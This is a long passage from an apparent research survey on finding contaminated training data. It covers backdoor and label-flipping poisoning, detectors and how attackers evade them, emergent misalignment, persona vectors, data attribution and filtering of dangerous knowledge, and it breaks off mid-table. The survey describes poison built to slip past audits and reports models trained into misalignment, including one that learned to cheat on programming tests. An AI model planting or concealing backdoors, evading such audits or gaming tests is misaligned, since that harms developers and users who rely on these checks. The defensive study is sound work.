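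Their method makes the difference larger. For the first 20 of 100 passes, training pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for the recorded label). This keeps the loss on ordinary examples from falling much further, but many planted examples are so easy to learn that their loss falls anyway. The method then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. During the remaining passes, it trains normally on the other 99% and raises the loss on the 1%, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

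The method can work without finding every planted example. At a poisoning rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 planted images. The method sets aside only 500 images, but it reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%. Ordinary accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for normal training on clean data, so the paper's claim that the two perform the same is too strong for this dataset. When the data contained no attack, the method lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so using it unnecessarily would do little harm.

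Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss works less well. Some planted images keep a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 planted images. Later in training, many clean images also have a low loss.

The method was least effective against an attack that combines ordinary features from several images, which still worked 29.8% of the time. It was also somewhat less effective against a trigger that blends a second picture into the whole image. Li and colleagues suspect that this trigger resembles patterns in clean photographs, the same problem as with the hat. Loss also falls more slowly with fewer planted examples, and 10% is far more than an attacker is likely to control in a web corpus.

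### Why a tool for cleaning errors can keep an attack

Methods that remove innocent errors flag examples that are hard for a model to fit. An isolated wrong label is hard to fit, but an image with a backdoor trigger is often easy to fit.

| Training example | Loss early in training | What a tool that drops high-loss examples does |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary truck labeled "truck" | Falls steadily | Keeps it |
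| An ordinary truck labeled "frog" by mistake | Stays high | Drops it |
| A rare kind of truck, correctly labeled | Stays high for a while | May drop it |
| A truck with the attacker's patch, labeled "frog" | Falls almost at once | Keeps it |

A tool that drops high-loss examples can increase the share of planted ones. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images carry a planted patch, and the tool drops the 20% of images with the highest loss. If it keeps all the patched images, their share rises from 1% to 1.25%. Training two networks that select examples for each other probably won't help, since both will learn the patch.

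Confident learning has a similar weakness. The model that checks a label hasn't trained on that example, but it has trained on other images with the same patch. Its prediction therefore matches the attacker's label, and the tool doesn't flag the example.

Conversely, a tool that looks for unusually easy examples will not find a typing error in a drug dose, and in a clean dataset it will pick out some of the most typical examples. A developer worried about both innocent errors and planted data has to check for each separately.

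A backdoor detector can tolerate many innocent labeling errors. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a detector that checks a trained classifier for a backdoor using a small set of clean images. The detector still worked when up to 30% of those images had wrong labels. It became less accurate when an attacker mixed mislabeled poison with correctly labeled poison, and its accuracy fell further as the amount of correctly labeled poison increased. Even a correct detection doesn't tell the developer which training examples caused the backdoor.

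### Attacks that change only the labels

The contrast between high and low loss weakens when the training images have no visible trigger. An attack called FLIP changes only the labels. The attacker records how a network learns from an ordinary backdoored dataset, then chooses label changes that lead a new network through similar stages of training. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 by changing 1,500 of the 50,000 labels. The resulting network classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the picture, although no training image contained the pattern.

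In this attack the changed labels tend to have a higher loss than the others, as innocent errors do, but the difference is too small to be very useful. A filter based on loss that caught 90% of the changed labels would also delete 14,382 correctly labeled images in the truck-to-deer attack, and 29,393 in an attack that made the network mistake dogs for cats.

Dey and Islam argue that many detectors fail because they rely on a network that has already learned the bad labels. To test this, they measured how often each image's label differed from the labels of the most similar images, changing only the network used to judge similarity. Their score is the probability that a changed label looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 50% is no better than chance. In the dog-to-cat attack, the score was 54.6% with the poisoned network and 96.7% with DINOv2, a public image model not trained on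 these labels. A network trained on the correct labels scored 99.5%, which shows that the problem comes from fitting wrong labels rather than from training on labels at all.

Their most successful audit used DINOv2 to compare each image with the average image of every class and flagged images that resembled another class more than their own. The researchers deleted the images each method flagged, trained a new network and repeated the attack. SPECTRE, in the table, is a more robust variant of spectral signatures.

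| Method | Images deleted, truck to deer | Attack success | Images deleted, dog to cat | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 99.7% | 0 | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 51.3% |
| Confident learning with DINOv2 | 2,981 | 51.3% | 2,728 | 67.3% |
| Class averages with DINOv2 | 2,981 | 0.2% | 2,728 | 24.3% |

Confident learning left much of the attack in place, even with the help of a model that hadn't seen the labels. In the dog-to-cat attack, it had a slightly higher detection score than the class-average audit (95.9% against 95.1%) but left more than twice as much of the attack. This happened because the score covers the ranking of all 50,000 images, while the developer deletes only the few thousand at the top, where confident learning placed fewer of the changed labels than the audit did.

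Dey and Islam also counted how many images of one class an attacker could relabel as another without the new label differing from those of most of their neighbours. There were none for trucks and deer, and 265 for dogs relabelled as cats. The audit removed all of the truck and deer attack, but left about a quarter of the dog and cat attack and about a quarter of two others with counts above zero. Since only one pair had a count of zero, this is weak evidence that the count can predict where the audit will work.

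An outside model doesn't help every detector. Activation clustering did far worse with DINOv2 on the dog-to-cat attack, because it looks for a group that forms only inside a network that has learned the backdoor. The class-average audit doesn't need such a group because it only checks whether the label suits the image. A dog labeled "cat" would get the same score whether a careless annotator or an attacker mislabeled it, so the audit can clean up both cases but can't tell them apart.

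### The strongest feature in the dataset

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that they tie to the attack's success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength by asking how much one more example changes the model. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the recorded label on examples with a feature, when exactly k other training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is then

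s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For example, one more picture of a rare dog breed may noticeably improve recognition of that breed, while one more picture with sky in it changes very little. A trigger has to take the model from almost never giving the attacker's answer to almost always giving it, so its strength must be high for at least some values of k. The researchers argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

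The method measures strength by training 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimating how much the presence of each training example raises the score on every other example. It then searches for groups of examples that strongly support one another, as images with the same trigger do, and deletes the 10% of images that appear most often in these groups.

The group of examples with the highest total support can be proved to be exactly the planted set if the trigger is stronger by a sufficient margin than any other feature with the same number of examples, and if the estimates of support are accurate enough. But the proof assumes that the number of planted examples is known, and finding the best group exactly is NP-hard. The practical version of the method tries ten sizes and uses an approximate search, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to it.

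In tests of eight attacks, networks trained without a defence correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After the deletions, the figure was at least 83% for every attack, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by two to three percentage points in most cases. A rival method did slightly better on six of the eight attacks but reached only 71% on one of the others. That method relies on the assumption that planted examples don't help a network classify clean ones, which can be false when the planted examples are correctly labelled.

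The new method nearly failed on one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. Each random half of the dataset contained over 1,200 planted images, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Training each network on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had planted, which a developer wouldn't know.

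The method also finds a strongest feature in any dataset, including one that nobody has attacked, so it can't show that a feature was planted. It also deletes a fixed 10% of the data, so when 750 of 50,000 images are planted, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images are clean. Training 100,000 copies of a large language model would be infeasible.

### Limiting the damage without finding the examples

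Other defences assume only that the number of planted examples is below some limit, and do not identify which ones they are. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a method by Levine and Feizi that divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines the models' answers.

Suppose a developer divides a collection of drug leaflets into 250 parts, trains a model on each part, and takes a majority vote on whether a drug is safe. If 160 models classify it as safe and 90 as unsafe, an attacker would have to change at least 35 votes to produce a tie. Each added leaflet goes into only one part and can change only one vote, so 34 planted leaflets cannot change the majority answer, whatever they contain. This guarantee, called a certificate, also covers innocent errors and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

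But each model learns from only 1/250 of the data. If five leaflets mention a rare drug, most of the models are trained on none of them. The approach relies on a model being able to do well using only features that appear in many examples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because real datasets contain many important features that appear only a few times. They report that in practice the method reduces accuracy considerably and can guarantee its answers only against a very small number of planted examples.

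### Attackers who know the defence

Unlike a typing error, planted data can be designed to evade a particular detector. An attacker who knows that a detector looks for a group of examples that stands apart from the rest can make the planted examples blend in with the clean ones. If the detector looks for wrong labels, the attacker can use correctly labelled poison. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that such poison also defeats basic spectral filters.

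Dey and Islam tested this by letting an attacker use the defender's own scoring program to choose which labels to change. The class-average audit had worked best against an attacker who ignored it, but in the dog-to-cat case it caught only 1.4% of the changed labels when the attacker tried to avoid it. The simpler check against similar images caught 58.5% of the same labels. Under an equally strict limit, an attacker trying to avoid the simpler check could get only 5 changed labels past it, compared with 579 for the class-average audit. Dey and Islam attribute this to the simpler check's coarse score, which can take only 21 values and so leaves an attacker little room to improve gradually.

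In these experiments, auditing with a method the attacker hadn't prepared for gave no better protection than using the expected one, so keeping the choice of audit secret didn't help much. In one case the unexpected method caught 45% of the changed labels, compared with 28% for the expected one, but the retrained networks were about equally vulnerable. Dey and Islam limited the attacker to choosing which labels to change, so a real attacker with more freedom might do better.

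Evading a detector can still weaken the attack. When the attacker had to keep each changed label's score below even a loose limit, the success rate of the truck-to-deer attack fell from 99.9% to 1.7%. No truck looks much like a deer, so hardly any labels could be changed without exceeding the limit. *HalluProbe* (2026) notes that correctly labeled poison is harder to find but generally makes a weaker backdoor. It suggests watching for unusual behaviour while the model is in use instead of relying on detecting the poisoned data.

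### Planted text

Text has no equivalent of a red square that is plainly out of place in every photograph. Some detectors look for odd language, such as a meaningless string in an otherwise normal sentence. *SCOUT* (2025) describes three medical attacks that can evade such detectors because their triggers are ordinary healthcare terms and the poisoned sentences read normally. The paper's own detector measures how strongly each word pushes a classifier towards a particular answer. Like the strongest-feature approach, it has difficulty separating triggers from legitimate signals, because a word such as "fever" may rightly have a large effect on a medical classifier. *SCOUT* covers classification and leaves generated text and attackers who know the method to future research.

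Researchers have also adapted image methods to text. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process computer code. Every attack in the paper succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. The method checks the examples under one label at a time. A pretraining corpus has no labels, so a developer would first have to find another way to divide it into groups.

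Other methods examine the trained model instead of the data. *BackFlush* (2026) summarises several. One treats unusually confident answers as a sign of a trigger, assuming that the trigger makes a poisoned model excessively certain. Another periodically trains copies of the model on clean data and examines how their adjustable numbers shift. A third assumes a particular harmful output and searches for inputs that produce it. *BackFlush* criticises most such methods for needing repeated training or an exhaustive search for triggers. The first method could also raise false alarms on memorised text, such as a famous poem, because a model may be just as certain about the next line.

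*ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for recovering triggers from a language model when the training data are unavailable, as they are for many public models. It tests four ways of drawing out a hidden behaviour. A recovered trigger could greatly help a developer who has the data, because searching a corpus for a known phrase is easy. The developer would still have to work out why the phrase was there, since someone may have written it on hundreds of pages for an innocent reason.

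For language models that take actions, such as running other software, Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous web text less weight and screening for poisoned data. They consider it more practical to monitor what the finished model does, because developers can't guarantee clean data.

### 250 documents among 100 million

No one seems to have published a measurement of how well any detector finds planted documents in a full pretraining corpus, but arithmetic shows how accurate one would have to be. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 250 are planted. A detector finds 99% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones, which would be an excellent result in most laboratory tests.

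| | Planted documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 250 | 99,999,750 |
| Flagged | About 248 | About 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 2 or 3 | About 99.9 million |

About one in 400 flagged documents is planted. At two minutes per document, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to check them all. For half of the flagged documents to be planted, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 2.5 clean documents per million.

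The same detector would look far better in a typical experiment. With 5,000 planted images among 50,000, as in the 10% tests of anti-backdoor learning, it would flag 4,950 planted images and only 45 clean ones. Such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how useful a detector would be on a web corpus.

The developer couldn't even tell from the number of flagged documents whether an attack had taken place. A clean corpus would produce about 100,000 false alarms, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 300. The 248 planted documents would add less than that, so the increase would look like chance variation even to a developer who knew the false alarm rate exactly.

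A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, the two detectors would agree in flagging about 245 planted documents and only 100 clean ones. In practice, both might well flag an unusual but clean document, such as a page in a rare dialect or a badly scanned table.

Searching for groups of similar documents can also narrow the list. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues all contained the same trigger followed by nonsense, and a phrase that recurs like this among the flagged pages would deserve attention. But website templates also repeat phrases on thousands of pages, and an attacker could vary the wording of planted claims that don't need a fixed trigger.

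False alarms matter less if the developer only wants a safe model and doesn't need to know who attacked it. Deleting everything the detector flags would remove only 0.1% of the corpus and leave two or three planted documents. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, even 100 planted documents weren't enough to create the backdoor. The developer would delete about 400 honest documents for every planted one, which is acceptable if they are ordinary web pages. But a detector is more likely to flag unusual pages, so it could remove much of the text about an obscure disease or in a rarely written language unless someone checks those pages separately.

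## How is value-laden data found, and should it be removed?

Value-laden data can be accurate, well written and typical of its source, so checks for mistakes or oddities often miss it. Developers can instead run a classifier on the text, measure which traits the text promotes inside a model, or estimate how much each example contributes to a particular model behaviour. Removing what they find usually helps but rarely solves the whole problem. The evidence for removal is strongest for specific dangerous knowledge that a model doesn't need. Removing all toxic language from pretraining data may be a mistake, since some exposure to it can make a model easier to control later.

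### Why checks for errors and outliers miss it

A fact-checker would pass a forum post whose author states the right dose but tells everyone to take 500 mg as a joke. An outlier test won't flag the post either if most posts on that forum are similar jokes. In a fine-tuning set full of reckless advice, the test would flag the one careful answer instead.

Backdoor detectors don't suit this data either. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues point out in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) that these detectors look for a trigger, or for a separate group of examples that share a label. The datasets that cause emergent misalignment usually have neither.

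Some harmful examples look innocent even to a careful reader. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which He, Xia and Henderson fine-tuned a chat model on just 100 harmless examples, chosen because their effect on the model resembled that of harmful ones. Attempts to get harmful answers from the model then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were unusually common among the selected examples. If these examples reflect any disposition, it may be a readiness to answer without first considering whether to.

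### Classifiers that read the text

A classifier or a general language model can read each example and rate how harmful it is. This works well when bad examples are mixed with good ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* tested WildGuard, a public classifier for harmful requests and answers, on a mix of equal amounts of good and bad advice. Given one example of each kind, WildGuard scored the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time.

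WildGuard was much less useful for deciding which bad examples mattered most. The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general test questions were misaligned. WildGuard correctly classed all the advice as unsafe, but removing the fifth it rated most harmful and retraining did not significantly change the result.

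A classifier also depends on its instructions. It can recognise an insult or a dangerous recommendation if someone has described what to look for, but nothing in those instructions would lead it to flag a bulleted list.

### Persona vectors

Language models represent many traits as directions in their internal activity. A persona vector is the direction for a character trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Researchers can find one by averaging a model's activity over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average for answers that don't. In Anthropic research published in 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues used persona vectors to flag fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted trait.

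Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for the score:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is a question, y is the answer in the training data and y′ is the answer the model would already give. The function a gives the model's average activity on an answer, and v is the persona vector. Suppose the training answer measures 7 in the direction of malice and the model's own answer measures 1. The score is 6, so training on this example should push the model towards malice. If the model's own answer also measured 7, the score would be zero, because the model would learn little new from the example. A simpler version, the vector filter, takes less computation because it measures only the training answer.

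Kowal and colleagues tested both versions on four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained malicious opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. The researchers ranked the examples by score, removed the highest and trained a model on the rest. Another model then rated how evil the trained model's answers were.

Persona vectors worked well on the opinions and the medical advice. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and the full score was less reliable than slower methods. A model that hasn't yet trained on thousands of wrong sums probably doesn't represent them as similar to malice. The main advantage is speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 142 seconds with the full score, compared with more than 19 minutes for a standard attribution method.

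The vector filter also did well on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% is toxic. Training on the whole English part raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small and near the bottom of the scale, so they are little evidence of how well the filter would handle more serious contamination.

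### An early warning at 5% bad data

A model's internal features can reveal a problem before its behaviour does. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples and measured a "toxic persona" feature that they had linked to emergent misalignment. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, although behavioural tests still showed 0% misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, which had also shown 0% misalignment.

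This shows that something in the training pushed the model towards a toxic persona, but not which examples were responsible. To find those, a developer would still have to score or read the training examples individually.

Wang and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, because they had chosen the feature by studying models that were already misaligned. In a partial test without that knowledge, they ranked all the features by how much each changed on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona and three features for sarcasm were in the top 100, few enough for a person to inspect. The researchers don't know whether anyone could tell which of the 100 cause harm without a known misbehaviour to test against. Their fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the important changes were easier to see than they would be after a developer's full training.

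### A harmful habit that nobody planted

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, looked for unknown problems in a real training set. It contains 378,341 pairs of answers that were part of the training data for OLMo 2, an open model. One answer in each pair is marked as accepted and the other as rejected, and training moves the model towards the accepted answers. Twenty language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them.

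The researchers represented each pair as the difference in the model's internal activity between the accepted and the rejected answer. They also represented each prompt from a set of real users' prompts as the difference between the model's answers after and before this training. They grouped the prompts and pairs whose differences pointed in similar directions. Some groups reflected harmless changes, such as a new habit of putting titles in bold. Another group contained harmful requests and pairs in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused.

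These pairs had taught the model to answer some harmful requests that it would normally refuse. When a harmful request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", the model gave a harmful answer 7.6% of the time. An ordinary safety test would probably miss this because it would present the harmful request alone.

Xiao and Aranguri looked for the pairs responsible by averaging the change in activity over 150 prompts that produced the behaviour and ranking every pair by its similarity to that average. They compared this ranking with those from a gradient-based method and from a language model that rated each answer's toxicity. They then removed the top 30,000 pairs on each list and retrained the model.

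| How the researchers chose the 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers after retraining | Cost of ranking all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 7.6% | |
| At random | 6.7% | |
| Gradient-based method | 5.8% | $320 |
| Language model as judge | 3.6% | $500 |
| Internal activity | 2.9% | $30 |

The judge did better than internal activity when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs (3.5% against 5.1%), so the best method depends on how much data a developer is willing to lose. Removing random pairs gave results from 6.7% to 8.2%, which suggests that differences of about one percentage point may be due to chance. The study also covers only one model family and one harmful behaviour.

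### Estimating what each example does to the model

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if an example counted for slightly more or less. Retraining without each example in turn would answer this directly but would take far too long. Influence functions use an approximation instead:

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the model's adjustable numbers affect its loss on the example. Training moves those numbers in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The gradient ∇φ measures how the same numbers affect the behaviour of interest, such as giving misaligned answers. H⁻¹ adjusts for some changes to the numbers mattering more than others. An example gets a positive score if training on it moves the model in a direction that increases the behaviour.

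*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* used such scores to choose its two small selections of bad advice, one of which caused up to three times as much misalignment as the other. The researchers divided the career advice into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each. The most influential group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth of the advice, and the least influential produced about 20 points less.

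Pruning is not an adequate remedy. Removing the most influential fifth of the bad career advice lowered misalignment only from 45% to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on a random 5% of the advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. A developer who finds that a small dataset consists mostly of bad advice would do better to discard it than to look for the worst examples.

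The scores also don't show what makes an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by those qualities had less effect than choosing them by influence score. Influence also varied by model, and on career and education advice, an example's influence on one model was sometimes negatively correlated with its influence on another.

Kowal and colleagues identify another weakness. Developers usually measure influence on one bad answer, which may pick out training examples that share the answer's incidental subjects. In one case, a model's answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The standard method linked it to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers instead measured influence on the persona vector for evil, they found text about conspiracy theories and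 criminality. This version also filtered the four test datasets better, with about the same amount of computation.

### Filtering nearly a million examples

Attribution has usually been too slow for large datasets. Reddy and colleagues, most of whom work at the data-curation company DatologyAI, sped it up by leaving out the H⁻¹ correction, computing gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model, and compressing the results. With these changes, eight high-end processors handled all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning collection, in about an hour.

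The first test of the method was on emergent misalignment, using the original datasets of insecure and secure code. The method scored each example by how closely its gradient resembled those of harmful answers from a model trained on the insecure set. For a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

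The researchers then compared Tulu 3 with 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset and removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar. They trained four models on the remainder, called SafeTulu, and attacked them by adding a specially optimised string of characters to harmful requests. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a language model judge | SafeTulu |
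|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to the Qwen model, whose rate fell by about 11 percentage points. Against a different attack, which uses a series of innocent questions to reach its goal, SafeTulu reduced success by three to seven points. An older gradient-based filter by He and colleagues did worse than SafeTulu on every model. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

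The 20% cutoff favours the new method over the judge. On Llama 3.2 1B, the judge worked best when it removed 10% of the data, which lowered the attack success rate to 35.0%, so the fairer comparison for that model is the new method's 30.3% against the judge's 35.0%. When they removed 40% of the data, both filters left the model easier to attack than no filter did, presumably because they discarded examples that supported safe behaviour.

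It is also unclear what the gradient filter detects. It removed 39% of the WildJailbreak subset, including a plain refusal to help share illegal pornography. It also tended to select examples with failed computer code and arithmetic told as a story. Reddy and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that short, direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. They also used only one set of unsafe answers as the target.

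None of these methods is best everywhere. Gradients did better than internal activity on the maths mistakes but worse on OLMo 2's answer pairs. Results also differ on whether one model's scores are useful for another. Reddy and colleagues used rankings from a tiny Qwen model to improve models from other families, while the rankings in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* transferred poorly between models. Scores may transfer better when they are used to find harmful examples in a mixed collection than when they are used to rank examples that are all harmful.

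### Filtering dangerous knowledge before training

The best evidence for removal comes from filtering out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers can filter this knowledge with tools similar to those used for value-laden data, though it isn't strictly value-laden, because a virology paper doesn't usually express a bad disposition.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, passed without further checks. The strictest version of the filter deleted all the others. A milder version sent some of them to a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples, to avoid deleting ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

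They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after pretraining tend to fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and alter.

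Filtering didn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, such as text from a web search. O'Brien and colleagues found that other safeguards could help prevent this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt defeated every defence they tried.

The result for facts may not apply to conduct. A rare laboratory technique appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. But cruelty and dishonesty appear in novels, court reports and history books, and a model needs some understanding of them to recognise a threat or a fraud.

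### Why some toxic text may help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model should see toxic language during pretraining. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25%.

As the share of 4chan text in the training data rose, models without steering wrote more toxic text but also became better at detecting it. The researchers then steered each model as it wrote, shifting parts of its internal activity away from toxicity. With steering, the models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained on none, though too much 4chan text made the results worse again. They also kept more of their general ability than models treated with several other methods.

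Li and colleagues explain this by noting that a model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions in its internal space, so rare concepts share directions with others. They define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same direction. In a toy model, a rare pattern became less entangled as examples of it became more common. If toxicity has a mostly separate direction, a developer can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

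The paper goes too far in claiming a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. Its models had about a billion parameters, and 4chan was the only toxic source. The benefit also depends on someone applying the treatment, and a person who downloads the model could skip it and be left with the more toxic version. The researchers advise against using as much as 25% toxic data.

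An earlier study, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), supports filtering. It found that further training on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but prompts could still elicit it. The researchers suspected that the models had memorised toxic pretraining data. Li and colleagues accept that later training tends to bypass a harmful ability instead of erasing it, but they argue that this is a reason for a model to learn to represent toxicity clearly from the start, rather than a reason to filter.

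The choice should depend partly on how the developer will release the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can keep the later safeguards in place, so it has more reason to train the model on some toxic text. If anyone can alter the model, it is safer if harmful abilities never form.

### Keeping the data but changing what it teaches

Adding good examples takes little effort and can reverse most emergent misalignment, as the retraining experiments showed, though some misalignment can remain in contexts that resemble the bad data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites research by Kaczér and colleagues that compared several ways to protect a model during training, including mixing in safe data. None fully prevented broad misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow task. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end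 of training.

Relabelling can turn a harmful example into a useful one. Xiao and Aranguri swapped the accepted and rejected answers in the 30,000 suspicious pairs from OLMo 2's training instead of deleting them, so that most of the pairs about harmful requests would teach the model to refuse. Harmful answers fell to 1.7%, compared with 2.9% after deletion, but the model's score on school mathematics fell from 72.5% to about 68%. Swapping random pairs lowered the score by a similar amount, so the likely cause is the many harmless pairs that the researchers reversed along with the harmful ones. Relabelling therefore needs a more precise list of harmful pairs than deletion does.

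Developers can also add context. Li and colleagues describe a method that adds a toxicity rating to pretraining text, so the model can learn what abuse looks like and that it differs from ordinary writing. For the forum post about the 500 mg dose, developers could add a note that the writer is giving dangerous advice as a joke.

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to fine-tuning. For example, a developer training a model on insecure code adds an instruction to write insecure code to each training request, then leaves it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) report that this reduces the unwanted behaviour in use. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* links their results to the earlier experiment with teaching requests, where the model could fit the insecure code by being helpful.

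Some misalignment returned in that experiment when prompts resembled class material, so inoculation may likewise leave bad behaviour that returns when someone asks for it. The developer also has to know what is wrong with the data to write the instruction. Inoculation is most useful when the data contain something worth learning, such as a programming skill, alongside conduct the model shouldn't adopt. If an example teaches nothing useful, deleting it is simpler.

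### Who decides what counts as contamination?

Every filter in these studies depends on someone's judgement of what is harmful. Li and colleagues used the definition of toxicity built into Perspective API, an automatic rating service. Reddy and colleagues instructed their language model judge to rate financial advice without a disclaimer, or a mention of a stressful topic, as mildly unsafe. Wang and colleagues did not count a model's wish for more power as misaligned unless it was malicious or illegal. Each choice suits some purposes, but a financial newspaper or a crisis helpline might reasonably choose differently.

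A filter can also remove discussion of a harm along with the harm itself. Kowal and colleagues looked for what made a model more evil and found that the strongest feature concerned the history of slavery and race relations. In their dataset, almost all the examples that activated it were malicious. In a general corpus, it would probably also pick out history books and accounts by enslaved people. A filter based on sarcasm would catch satire and harsh reviews as well as reckless advice.

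Dialect causes a related problem, because a classifier trained on outsiders' judgements can mistake affectionate slang for abuse. Removing such conversations gives a model fewer chances to learn the difference, and a filter built from that model could repeat the mistake. *RealToxicityPrompts* raised the question of whether biases in the models that select training data cause side effects, but left it to future research. A filter's effects on the mix of languages can also be hard to predict. In one part of Tulu 3, the gradient filter removed English conversations at about one and a half times the average rate, although nobody had set it to filter by language.

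Some people want developers to keep pretraining data broad and teach good conduct afterwards, because users can't see what a company has deleted and restoring a missing viewpoint takes a lot of further training. The usual reply is that unfiltered data gives most weight to whoever writes most online, including people who spread abuse or propaganda, and that a company is responsible for what its product says.

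The case for removal is strongest when most people agree that the text could cause severe harm and it has little other use. Instructions for making a weapon fit that description much better than offensive political opinions do. Dealing with contested material in later training has the advantage that developers can make different choices from the same starting point.

A developer who filters data can reduce the damage by publishing the criteria and asking speakers of each dialect, and people with different politics, to review samples of what the filter removed. Reddy and colleagues released a tool that lets others choose how much of Tulu 3 to remove and from which parts, although the researchers' choice of unsafe answers still determines the ranking.

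## What can the source of the data show that its content cannot?

The source of a bad example can show who had the chance to insert it, when it appeared and what else the same people changed. This evidence can make an attack seem much more or less likely, but an innocent explanation may fit it equally well. It exists only if someone kept records before anything went wrong. Even perfect records don't show that the data is true, because an honest source can make a mistake or be tricked.

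### How evidence changes the odds of an attack

Suppose a developer finds that a public medical wiki gives a drug dose as 500 mg instead of 50 mg. The wiki records every edit, so the developer can check who could have made the change, when it was made, whether other accounts made edits at the same time, and whether this and any other errors all serve one outcome.

A finding is evidence of an attack only if it is more common in attacks than in innocent errors. Suppose attackers plant about one in a thousand of the wrong doses on such sites, so the odds of an attack are about 1 to 1,000. If new accounts make 50% of the planted errors but only 5% of the innocent ones, learning that a new account made the change multiplies the odds by ten. The table adds three more findings, with illustrative percentages.

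| Finding | How often it accompanies a planted error | How often it accompanies an innocent error | Odds of an attack so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new account made the change | 50% | 5% | 1 to 100 |
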